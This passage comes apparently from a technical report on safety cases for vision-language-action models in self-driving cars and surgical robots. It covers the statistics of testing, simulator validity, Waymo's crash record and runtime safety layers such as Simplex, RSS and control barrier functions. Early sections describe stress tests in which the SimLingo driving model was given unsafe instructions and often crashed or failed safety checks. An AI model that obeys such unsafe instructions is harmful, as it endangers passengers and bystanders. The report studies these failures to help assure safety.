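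RAISE tells the analyst to search the system's own documents for evidence to support each of the smallest claims. SimLingo's main document, the paper by Renz and colleagues, offers little support for the claim about rejection. The model has a switch for handling instructions. In one position, it predicts a path for any instruction, even one to hit an object, and the researchers check the path without carrying it out. In the other, it has to reject unsafe instructions. The average success rate of 73% measures how well the model follows instructions in the first position. Renz and colleagues also trained the model to refuse, but the paper's main results don't include a refusal rate for the second position.

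Other researchers' tests count against the claim. SimLingo often crashed when Xie and colleagues gave it unsafe instructions, even with a safety prompt. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested SimLingo on six requests that conflicted with safety, such as parking in an occupied bay, cutting in dangerously or following another vehicle less than a second behind. SimLingo never completed the forbidden action, but none of its six runs passed the safety check. LMDrive, another VLA model that Yu and colleagues drew on for their patterns, passed five. Six runs are too few to estimate a rate, and the result also depends on the software that connected each model to the simulator.

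Test results also cast doubt on the claim about accepting safe instructions. You et al. tested instructions in pairs, such as turning left and going straight at the same junction, when both were safe. A car that always turns left would obey one instruction in that pair without responding to language at all. SimLingo carried out 30 of 384 instructions, and both instructions in only two of the 192 pairs. Many tasks went well beyond its training, such as finding a numbered bay in an underground car park, but even on simpler tasks, such as turns and lane changes, it carried out only 13.5% of instructions.

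The argument itself also has some gaps. Yu and colleagues do not define "sufficiently safe" with a number, so no result could clearly refute the top claim. They give safe events no risk rating, although a car that accepts a reasonable instruction to overtake can still hit the van. One reason they give for accepting safe instructions is that the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points, which makes sense in the CARLA simulator but does not describe a harm to passengers.

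RAISE also requires each instruction to be labelled safe or dangerous in its context. The label may change after the car has started following the instruction, for instance when an oncoming vehicle comes round a bend. Yu and colleagues plan to cover ambiguous and adversarial instructions later. *Vision and Language* (2026) also treats unclear, conflicting and unsafe instructions as an open problem for driving.

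A developer would also have to support the two patterns with results from the same version and settings, because refusing more dangerous instructions usually means refusing more safe ones. *HazardArena* (2026) measured this trade-off on robot tasks, using a separate model to judge each planned action. Given both the image and the text, one judge stopped 87% of unsafe actions and 15% of safe ones. Given only the text, it stopped every unsafe action but also 30% of the safe ones. A developer using this judge couldn't claim that it stops 100% of unsafe actions and only 15% of safe ones, because neither setting produced both results.

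### An illustrative argument for lifting tissue

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites a 2022 paper on how to develop safety cases for medical devices that learn. The argument below for the tissue-lifting robot is an illustration written for this report, not a published safety case.

Suppose a surgeon removing a gallbladder tells the robot to grasp the organ and lift it. The top claim is that the risk of injury from this movement is no greater than when a surgeon controls the same robot by hand. The case covers one robot, one type of gripper and adult patients without severe inflammation. It assumes that a surgeon is watching and can stop the robot.

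Hazard analysis would identify several ways the lift could injure the patient. The robot could grasp the wrong structure, pull too hard, or hit something on the way. Each hazard needs its own branch of the argument. The branch for pulling too hard rests on the claim that, throughout the lift, the force on the tissue stays below the level that would damage it. Six smaller claims support this one.

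| Claim | Evidence needed | What current research supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The force limit is right for this tissue | Experiments on living tissue that relate force to damage | Nothing from the trials of GASv2, GR00T-H or SRT-H, which set no limit |
| The robot measures force accurately at the gripper | Calibration tests, including with worn instruments | Instruments with force feedback exist, but these trials did not report using them |
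| The policy stays below the limit in normal lifts | A force recording from every trial, including failed ones | Nothing. The GASv2 trials kept no record of force |
| The robot stops pulling if the tissue sticks or begins to tear | Trials in which researchers cause these problems on purpose | Nothing. GR00T-H cannot detect tearing |
| The robot questions an order to lift tissue that cannot bear it | The same order given in safe and unsafe scenes | Nothing. None of these trials tested refusal |
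| Stopping leaves the tissue in a safe state | Timed stops, and animal trials that compare releasing, holding and lowering | Engineers can time a stop, but these trials did not compare the responses |

The first two claims could support much of the argument. If the limit is right and the measurement is accurate, engineers could build a controller that caps the force whatever the policy does, and test it by ordinary methods. The other branches would still be needed. A small artery may tear at a force that the gallbladder wall tolerates, so the limit is right only if the robot has grasped the right structure.

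The argument also needs a reason to believe that results carry over to patients. To apply evidence from a dead pig's stomach to a living person's gallbladder, a developer would have to show that the differences in strength, blood flow and movement don't matter, or test again. GR00T-H succeeded much less often on pig organs than on a suture pad, which is a reason to expect that these differences do matter.

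Most of the last column is empty because researchers have sensibly started by studying whether robots can complete tasks. Much of the missing evidence looks obtainable. A developer could begin with a narrower claim, such as that the robot is safe enough for supervised trials on animal tissue outside the body, and extend the case as results come in. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) similarly recommends limiting safety claims for autonomous robots in nuclear plants to specific parts of the system.

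### Confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. A well-organised document can make the resulting weak conclusion look strong.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They missed the design flaws that probably caused the fire.

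RAISE is vulnerable to the same problem. The analyst looks in the system's own documents for support for each claim, and no step requires a search for evidence against it. An analyst could follow the procedure and never come across the collisions that Xie and colleagues recorded.

One remedy is to include the counter-evidence in the safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) provides templates for "argument defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. The failed safety checks in *Language2Drive* would be a defeater for the claim that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions. The developer would have to show why those failures don't apply, improve the model, or withdraw the claim. This works only if someone looks hard for defeaters, and the people who built the system are rarely the best people to do that.

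Independent assessors have less reason than developers to protect a safety case's conclusion. In *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Wagner (2026) observes that far more effort has gone into building safety cases than into methods for evaluating them. His method compares a developer's argument with safety cases that experts have already reviewed, then examines the quality of the evidence separately. He has applied it to cases from several autonomous-vehicle developers.

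Comparing a new safety case with a reviewed one is a good way to find missing claims, but only if the reviewed case contains them. If neither has a claim about passengers' instructions, the assessor may not notice the gap. Appointing an independent assessor also does not guarantee that the work is properly checked. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project's independent adviser had not done so.

Measured indicators make a claim easier to refute. A developer might claim that the gripper will exceed its force limit in no more than one lift in 10,000, then test how often it does. If the rate is higher, the claim is false, however persuasive the argument for it. The developer has to choose the indicator and the threshold before seeing the results, and run enough trials to estimate such a low rate reliably.

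Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) shows how a robotaxi company uses some of these ideas. The top claim is that the company's driving system presents no unreasonable risk. Three claims support this: the company manages safety responsibly, the vehicle can cope with component failures, and it drives at least as well as a competent human. The evidence for the third comes from simulation, closed test tracks and public roads. Motional reviews the case whenever it changes the software or the area of operation, and whenever monitoring or an investigation finds a problem, so it can reopen a claim after approval.

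A VLA developer could adopt the same structure, but the third claim would be much harder to support. Motional describes separate perception, prediction and planning systems, each of which can supply its own evidence. The developer would also need a more independent approval process. Motional's Safety Review Board, made up of leaders from across the company, approves the safety cases, accepts the remaining risk and decides whether a release goes ahead. With a driverless public service planned for 2026, these leaders had a strong interest in approving the safety case.

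## How much testing would be enough?

A developer might claim that a gripper exceeds its force limit in no more than one lift in 10,000. Supporting that claim through repeated trials alone would take about 30,000 lifts of tissue without a single failure. The equivalent test for road deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Other methods need fewer real trials, but each relies on an assumption that is hard to check for a VLA model.

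### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of trials, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of failure in another. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which so long a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

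The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

SRT-H's eight successful gallbladder procedures are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%. A robot that failed that often would still have a one in 20 chance of completing eight procedures in a row. SRT-H's actual failure rate may be much lower.

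Showing that a policy's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials if none fail and 473 if one does. The developer has to fix the number of trials in advance, because someone who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 299 trials in a row without a failure, even from a policy that fails more than 1% of the time.

### Many steps in one operation

A suture with 29 independent steps succeeds only if every step does. For the whole suture to succeed 90% of the time, each step needs a success rate of

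$$0.9^{1/29} \approx 0.996,$$

or about 99.6%. GR00T-H averaged 64% per step on pork belly. Nelson and colleagues tested each step ten times, so even the steps that succeeded every time could have failure rates of up to 26%.

Showing a 99.6% success rate for one step takes about 825 trials without failure, and doing so for all 29 steps takes nearly 24,000. Testing complete sutures takes far fewer trials. If the robot completed 29 in a row (the match with the number of steps is a coincidence), that would support a success rate of at least 90%. The step-by-step method needs more trials because it assumes that every step has the lowest success rate consistent with its own test results. Testing complete sutures also covers the awkward positions that one step leaves for the next, such as a needle held at a poor angle. Separate tests are still useful for finding which step to improve.

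### When trials are not independent

Three hundred lifts on ten gallbladders provide less evidence than 300 independent trials, because an unusually slippery gallbladder makes all 30 lifts on it more likely to fail. A common correction divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per gallbladder and $\rho$ measures how similar the results on one gallbladder are. With $\rho = 0.2$, the 300 lifts are equivalent to about 44 independent ones. If all of them succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 6.6%, instead of the 1% for 300 independent lifts.

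Nelson and colleagues reduced this problem in their main suturing test by changing the robot's configuration, the pad's position and the needle's placement after each round of attempts. But GR00T-H made all 20 of its attempts on a silicone pad, so together they count as one observation of how it performs on silicone.

Steps within an operation also affect one another. A bad grasp makes the next handover harder, and a well-lit scene makes every step easier. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can therefore give an estimate for the whole operation that is too low or too high.

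Self-driving cars that run the same network share its weaknesses, whereas human drivers make different mistakes from one another. If the network misreads an unusual set of temporary traffic lights, every car that reaches them may fail in the same way. Miles driven on dry streets also provide little evidence about how safely the cars drive in snow, however many miles the fleet covers.

### Deaths per hundred million miles

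Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, applied the failure-free formula to roads. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous car is no worse, a fleet would have to drive

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, which puts the requirement at roughly 215 to 270 million miles.

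Real fleets will sometimes be involved in deaths, and measuring the death rate then takes much longer. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

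Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove a car's safety by test-driving it before release, at least for deaths. Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo, the biggest US robotaxi company, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo put its total at 271.3 million miles as of the end of June 2026. The increase works out to roughly half a million miles a day. At that rate, covering RAND's 275 million miles would take about a year and a half, and 8.8 billion would take almost 50 years. But Waymo drove most of its miles after it had started carrying the public, so they could not have informed the decision to let it start.

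### Getting more from fewer real trials

Developers can test dangerous situations directly instead of waiting for them to occur. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) collected ten years of fatal crash records from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how the company's software would have handled most of the crashes. This approach assumes that the tested situations include the ones that are dangerous for the new policy, and human crashes are an incomplete guide to those. For example, Alpamayo 1.5 described nonexistent speed bumps on an empty residential road, a setting few people would include in a list of dangerous scenarios.

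Software can also search for failures, for example by varying the position of the parked van, the speed of the oncoming car and the angle of the sun until the car under test crashes, then trying similar cases. This finds faults efficiently, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the search is designed to pick unlikely situations. If it finds no failures, the policy may be safe, or the search may have been unable to create a situation in which the policy fails.

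Importance sampling does produce a rate. The tester makes rare situations more common than they really are, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If $f(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs on real roads and $g(x)$ is how often it occurs in the test, the estimated failure rate over $n$ trials is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{trial } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

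Suppose an oncoming motorcycle is hidden from view in one of every 10,000 passes around a parked van, and the policy crashes in a fifth of those cases and in no others. In ordinary traffic, a tester would need about five million passes to see 100 crashes. If the tester hides a motorcycle in one pass out of ten, about 5,000 passes are enough, and each crash is counted as a thousandth of a crash because hidden motorcycles are 1,000 times as common in the test. Both methods give an estimate of two crashes per 100,000 passes. But the second estimate assumes that the tester knows how often motorcycles are hidden on real roads. If the true figure is one in 1,000, that estimate is ten times too low, and more testing will not reveal the error.

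### How well simulators predict real results

These methods usually need a simulator because hiding motorcycles from a car on a public street would be unsafe. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic. It reports an estimate, based on about 6,000 episodes, that Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashes once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. This estimate predicts real crashes only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic, and checking that requires comparing the estimate with the same software's record on the road. The test also gave Autoware's planning module the true positions of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights. A VLA model has no separate planner to test this way, so the simulator must supply realistic camera images, and any flaw in them is another source of error.

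Surgical researchers have compared simulation with reality more directly. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model as the simulator, trained on video and movement recordings from a da Vinci research robot. The simulation starts from one real endoscope image. The policy outputs a series of movements, the world model generates the next 12 video frames, and the policy outputs its next movements based on the last frame. A second network then classifies the finished video as a success or a failure.

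Zbinden and colleagues tested three VLA models, each half trained and fully trained, on four suturing tasks. Each of the six versions attempted each task ten times on the real robot, and the simulated attempts started from the same images. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, but the simulator overestimated success by about 15 percentage points. It sometimes showed a needle jumping into a gripper that had missed it. An earlier version of the simulator, trained without recordings of failures, overestimated success by 32 points when people judged the videos.

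Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, which Nelson and colleagues released in 2026, covers nine types of robot. They replayed recorded movements through it and measured how closely 72 generated frames resembled the real video. The match was better for benchtop scenes than for tissue. Visual similarity is weak evidence that the simulator predicts success, because an image can look almost right overall while showing a thin needle just outside the gripper.

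The best evidence on outcomes comes from a faster simulator built from it. Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams*, trained the model further on suturing and compressed it to run in real time. They then repeated the comparison with the six policies:

| Task | Correlation between simulated and real success |
|---|---|
| Throwing a stitch | 0.77 |
| Picking up the needle | 0.67 |
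| Tying the knot | −0.24 |
| Handing over the needle | −0.39 |
| All four together | 0.70 |

The combined figure looks respectable partly because some tasks are easier than others, both in simulation and in reality. It would not help a developer choose between policies for knot tying. The figures for individual tasks are also very uncertain. With only six policies per task, even a correlation of 0.77 is not statistically significant by the usual two-sided test. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues found that the model often drew the thread wrongly where it crossed itself, and they don't consider the simulator a substitute for slower, more accurate simulators on delicate two-handed tasks.

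This simulator underestimated success by 12 percentage points on average, whereas the earlier one overestimated it, so there is no standard correction. Errors of this size matter little when a developer is choosing between a policy that succeeds 20% of the time and one that succeeds 80% of the time, but they matter a great deal when the claim is a failure rate below 1%. Running a million simulated trials removes the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but it does not reduce the simulator's own error.

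### The record of driverless fleets

Waymo's crash record is the largest body of real-world evidence on driverless cars. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by company researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study's main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than with human drivers. Waymo has since updated the figures using the same methods.

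In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body independent of Waymo, published the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Analysis | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
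| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

Both analyses exclude motorways from the figures for human drivers. They give similar estimates of how much lower Waymo's injury rate is, but different rates for human drivers, which depend on several disputed choices.

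One difficulty in comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers is that people don't report every crash. Until June 2025, federal rules required Waymo to report even minor contact. The damage threshold is now closer to the one for police reports, but human drivers in the US don't tell the police about roughly a third of injury crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Teoh and colleagues instead read 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported, or might have.

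The choice of area also matters. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold difference. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers in both comparisons, with 90% fewer injury crashes by Waymo's calculation and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues', although the two cover different periods.

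The average human driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars with people as they actually drive, but note that beating this average does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo's advantage shrinks only slightly when the comparison is with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

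Driverless cars have lower injury figures partly because many of them are empty. A human-driven car always has someone in it, but about half of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody on board. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crashes by several companies' driverless cars that involved an evident injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes by human-driven cars. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't measure how well the car drives.

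Jang also found that towing is a poor guide to crash severity. In 791 crashes, only the automated car was towed, although it had usually been standing still when the other vehicle hit it. Fleet operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

The evidence on deaths remains the weakest part of the record. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about one over the same distance on the same roads, so a fleet that only matched them would have none about a third of the time. Waymo's newer figures combine fatal crashes with those causing serious injuries. Waymo had about three such crashes where the human benchmark predicts 58, which is strong evidence that it has fewer severe crashes overall but doesn't establish a separate death rate.

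### A different model needs its own evidence

The formulas estimate the failure rate of the system that was tested, here Waymo's software together with its sensors, cars, remote staff and choice of streets. None of these miles is evidence about how Alpamayo 2 Super or SimLingo would drive, because another model could brake later, misread different signs or respond badly to a passenger's instruction. Even Waymo's total combines miles from different versions of its system, since the software changed over the years.

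Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has not operated. Cruise, another robotaxi company, ran driverless cars in some of the same cities. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Nobody can calculate Cruise's crash rate from these figures, because only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

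A VLA developer could still use the same method, with the same human benchmarks and crash definitions. Showing an injury-crash rate below Waymo's human benchmark would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, and a model as good as Waymo's would have a better than even chance of driving that far without one. A test fleet with safety drivers could cover that distance, but assessors would have to decide which of the drivers' interventions had prevented an injury.

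Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its system is "safe enough" before each release. It later uses crash figures to check whether that process worked, but does not treat them as proof that the system is safe enough.

### From silicone to patients

Surgery has no equivalent of a fleet of cars. Most of the data that Nelson and colleagues assembled are recordings of operations on people in which a surgeon controlled the robot. A developer could compare a policy's predicted movements with the surgeon's, but that would only be an open-loop test. Only three hours of the data come from living animals.

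Real trials are slow as well. Zbinden and colleagues describe calibrating the robot and cameras for each task, resetting the scene by hand after each attempt, and running attempts one at a time. If each attempt took ten minutes, the 29,956 trials needed to show a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take about 5,000 hours. Running that many trials is expensive but possible on silicone and would be indefensible on living animals, so surgical evidence has to build up in stages, with fewer trials as the setting becomes more realistic.

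| Stage | What it adds | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom, such as a silicone pad | Many repeatable trials; faults provoked on purpose | How real tissue stretches and tears |
| Ex vivo tissue | Natural variation in shape, texture and strength | Bleeding, breathing and healing |
| Living animals | Blood loss, movement and injuries that appear days later | Human anatomy and disease |
| First patients | Performance in a real operation, with a surgeon ready to take over | Uncommon injuries |
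| Larger controlled trial | Comparison with surgeons on similar patients | Very rare injuries; other hospitals and patients |

Each move down the table relies on the assumption that failures at one stage resemble failures at the next. That assumption can be badly wrong. In *SurgVIL*, GR00T-H completed the needle task far less often on animal tissue than on a suture pad. A developer therefore cannot treat 3,000 phantom trials and 30 animal trials as 3,030 equivalent trials.

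The early human stages are too small to establish a low injury rate. Even if none of 30 patients were seriously injured, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%. A controlled trial can provide stronger evidence, but it has to be large. Suppose surgeons cause a certain complication in 2% of operations, and the developer wants to show that the robot's rate is at most one percentage point higher. If the two rates are actually equal, the trial needs about 2,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the robot meets this limit, at 95% one-sided confidence.

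Surgeons and engineers can partly make up for a small number of trials by measuring more in each one. If they record only whether a tear occurred, a gentle lift and a near miss count as the same result. If the robot logs the peak force of every lift, 50 lifts can show whether the policy normally stays far below the limit or often comes close to it. Estimating how often it would exceed the limit still requires an assumption about rare, extreme lifts, which are the least likely to appear among the 50.

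## Can a separate safety layer protect against the model's errors?

A separate safety layer can keep some of a vision-language-action model's errors from causing harm. It works best for errors that show up in something easy to measure, such as the distance to the car ahead or the force on a gripper. Engineers place a simple component between the model and the motors that blocks any movement beyond a limit. They can check this rule even though they can't check every movement the model might output. If the rule is right and the measurements it uses are accurate, the limit holds whatever the model outputs.

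A separate safety layer leaves an assessor with much less to verify, but it covers only the hazards its designers wrote rules for. For example, a force limit would not stop a robot from gently lifting the wrong organ.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller, here the VLA model, with a simpler baseline controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines. The advanced controller performs better but has no safety guarantee. The baseline controller is simple enough to verify, and in a self-driving car it might only brake while staying in the lane. A decision module chooses which one controls the machine.

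The decision module has to switch early enough for the baseline controller to succeed. No controller could prevent a crash if a car were one metre behind a parked van at 50 kilometres an hour. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore defines a set of recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The module switches a little before the machine would leave this set. The margin depends on how fast the situation can change and how often the module checks it. A car approaching the van at 14 metres a second, with ten checks a second, travels 1.4 metres between checks, so it needs a margin of at least that distance.

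In the traditional design, the baseline controller stays in charge once it takes over, so one false alarm would end the car's journey. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks safety during operation, so the baseline controller doesn't need to be verified in advance. In one of its case studies, F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands. Such checks are harder in surgery because soft tissue responds much less predictably than an aircraft does.

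Switching suddenly between controllers can also be dangerous. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes blending the two controllers' outputs to smooth the transition. Blending could work when the controllers issue slightly different braking commands, but not when one would pull out and the other would wait.

### Safe distances for cars

For driving, the best-known checkable conditions come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The minimum safe distance behind another car is

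$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right).$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate $b_{\max}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a$ for the whole response time and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$.

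*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for $\rho$ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$. If both cars travel at 50 kilometres an hour, the four terms are 4.2, 0.1, 26.2 and 12.1 metres. Subtracting the last from the sum of the first three gives a safe distance of about 18.4 metres. Behind a parked van the last term is zero, so the distance rises to 30.5 metres.

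When the gap becomes too small, the car must start braking within the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does so will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules both for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling towards each other.

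The formula uses the safety layer's response time, which is a good reason to keep that layer separate from a slow model. With a response time of 0.6 seconds, the formula would give a distance of 25 metres between the two moving cars instead of 18.

To pass the van, the car also needs a safe distance from oncoming traffic. If both cars travel at 50 kilometres an hour and the same values apply to each, the distance is 61 metres. That is enough for both cars to stop before they meet, provided the oncoming driver brakes, but not enough for the first car to finish passing.

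As Hasuo explains, RSS fits into a Simplex design. The decision module checks the distances and the baseline controller brakes if they are unsafe, so nobody has to verify the complex model. But engineers must derive and prove a rule for each type of situation, and the model drives without this protection where no rule applies.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows smaller corrections than a complete change of controller. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method with cars in mind. Let $x$ be the state of the machine and $u$ the action, and suppose the state changes at the rate $f(x) + B(x)u$. Engineers choose a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In the form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives, $h$ is a control barrier function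 if, at every state,

$$\sup_{u \in U}\; \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x) + B(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where $U$ is the set of available actions and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. This means that some available action always keeps $h$ from falling too fast, and the permitted rate shrinks to zero at the edge. A filter then replaces the model's proposed action with the closest one that satisfies the inequality. A machine that starts in the safe region stays there.

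For a gripper near an artery, $h$ could be the distance to a boundary drawn around the vessel. Suppose the motors set the gripper's speed directly and $\alpha(h)$ is $2h$ per second. The gripper can then approach at up to 20 millimetres a second when it is 10 millimetres from the boundary, and up to 2 millimetres a second when it is 1 millimetre away. At the boundary it can't move any closer, but it can still move sideways or back.

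The guarantee assumes that the machine can carry out the correction. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the filter may have no solution when the safety condition conflicts with the limits of the motors or brakes. For systems with linear dynamics, they give tests of where a solution exists. When there are disturbances, according to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), the guarantee applies only to a relaxed version of the safe region, so the gripper might slightly cross the boundary.

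### No-go zones and force limits in surgery

The boundary around the artery is a no-go zone, which surgical engineers also call a virtual fixture. The robot's controller blocks any movement into it, whether the command comes from a surgeon or a model. No-go zones suit rigid bone. ArthroCut, the knee-replacement model, already blocks cuts whose values fall outside the surgical plan.

Soft organs move with breathing and when the gripper pulls on them, so a protective zone that stays fixed relative to the robot could stop covering the artery it was meant to protect. Su and colleagues enforced speed and workspace limits in their trials of a two-armed robot, but they used a soft artificial target with no breathing motion or bleeding.

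A force limit must allow for the time the robot takes to stop. If tissue resists like a spring of stiffness $k$, the gripper pulls at speed $v$ and the robot takes time $\Delta t$ to detect the force and stop, the controller has to act at

$$F_{\text{stop}} = F_{\max} - k\,v\,\Delta t.$$

Suppose the tissue tolerates 3 newtons and resists with an extra 0.2 newtons for each millimetre of stretch, and the gripper pulls at 20 millimetres a second. The force then rises by 4 newtons a second. A controller with a delay of 0.1 seconds must act at 2.6 newtons, and one with a delay of 0.5 seconds must act at 1 newton, which might be too little to lift the tissue. Tissue that stiffens as it stretches needs a larger margin. Pulling more slowly reduces the margin needed.

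### Adapting the limits to the road

Fixed limits suit some conditions much better than others. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated RSS following distances for two cars travelling at 90 kilometres an hour. The following car needed 40.5 metres with good brakes and grip, but 695 metres if it was on ice and the car in front was not. A car that always kept the longer distance would be useless in ordinary traffic.

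One proposal is to divide the operational design domain into many small regions, such as flat dry roads or hills with ice patches, and prove safe distances for each. The car would switch to a cautious region before it detected ice, for example when approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather. Each proof holds within its region, but the car could still select the wrong region.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to make a similar selection in *VLM-CASE*. Every two seconds, the model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting in a camera image. A table converts the surface label into a friction value: 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow. The software lowers the assumed braking rate in the RSS formula to match and adds distance in poor visibility. It also limits braking and steering together, because tyres that are braking hard have less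 grip left for turning. At 50 kilometres an hour, the shortest braking distance that friction allows is about 12 metres on a dry road and 49 on snow.

The table compares this system in the CARLA simulator with a version that always assumed a dry road and good visibility.

| Test | Adapted limits | Fixed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard, three sets of conditions | 54 of 54 succeeded | 44 of 54 |
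| The same test, snow only | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
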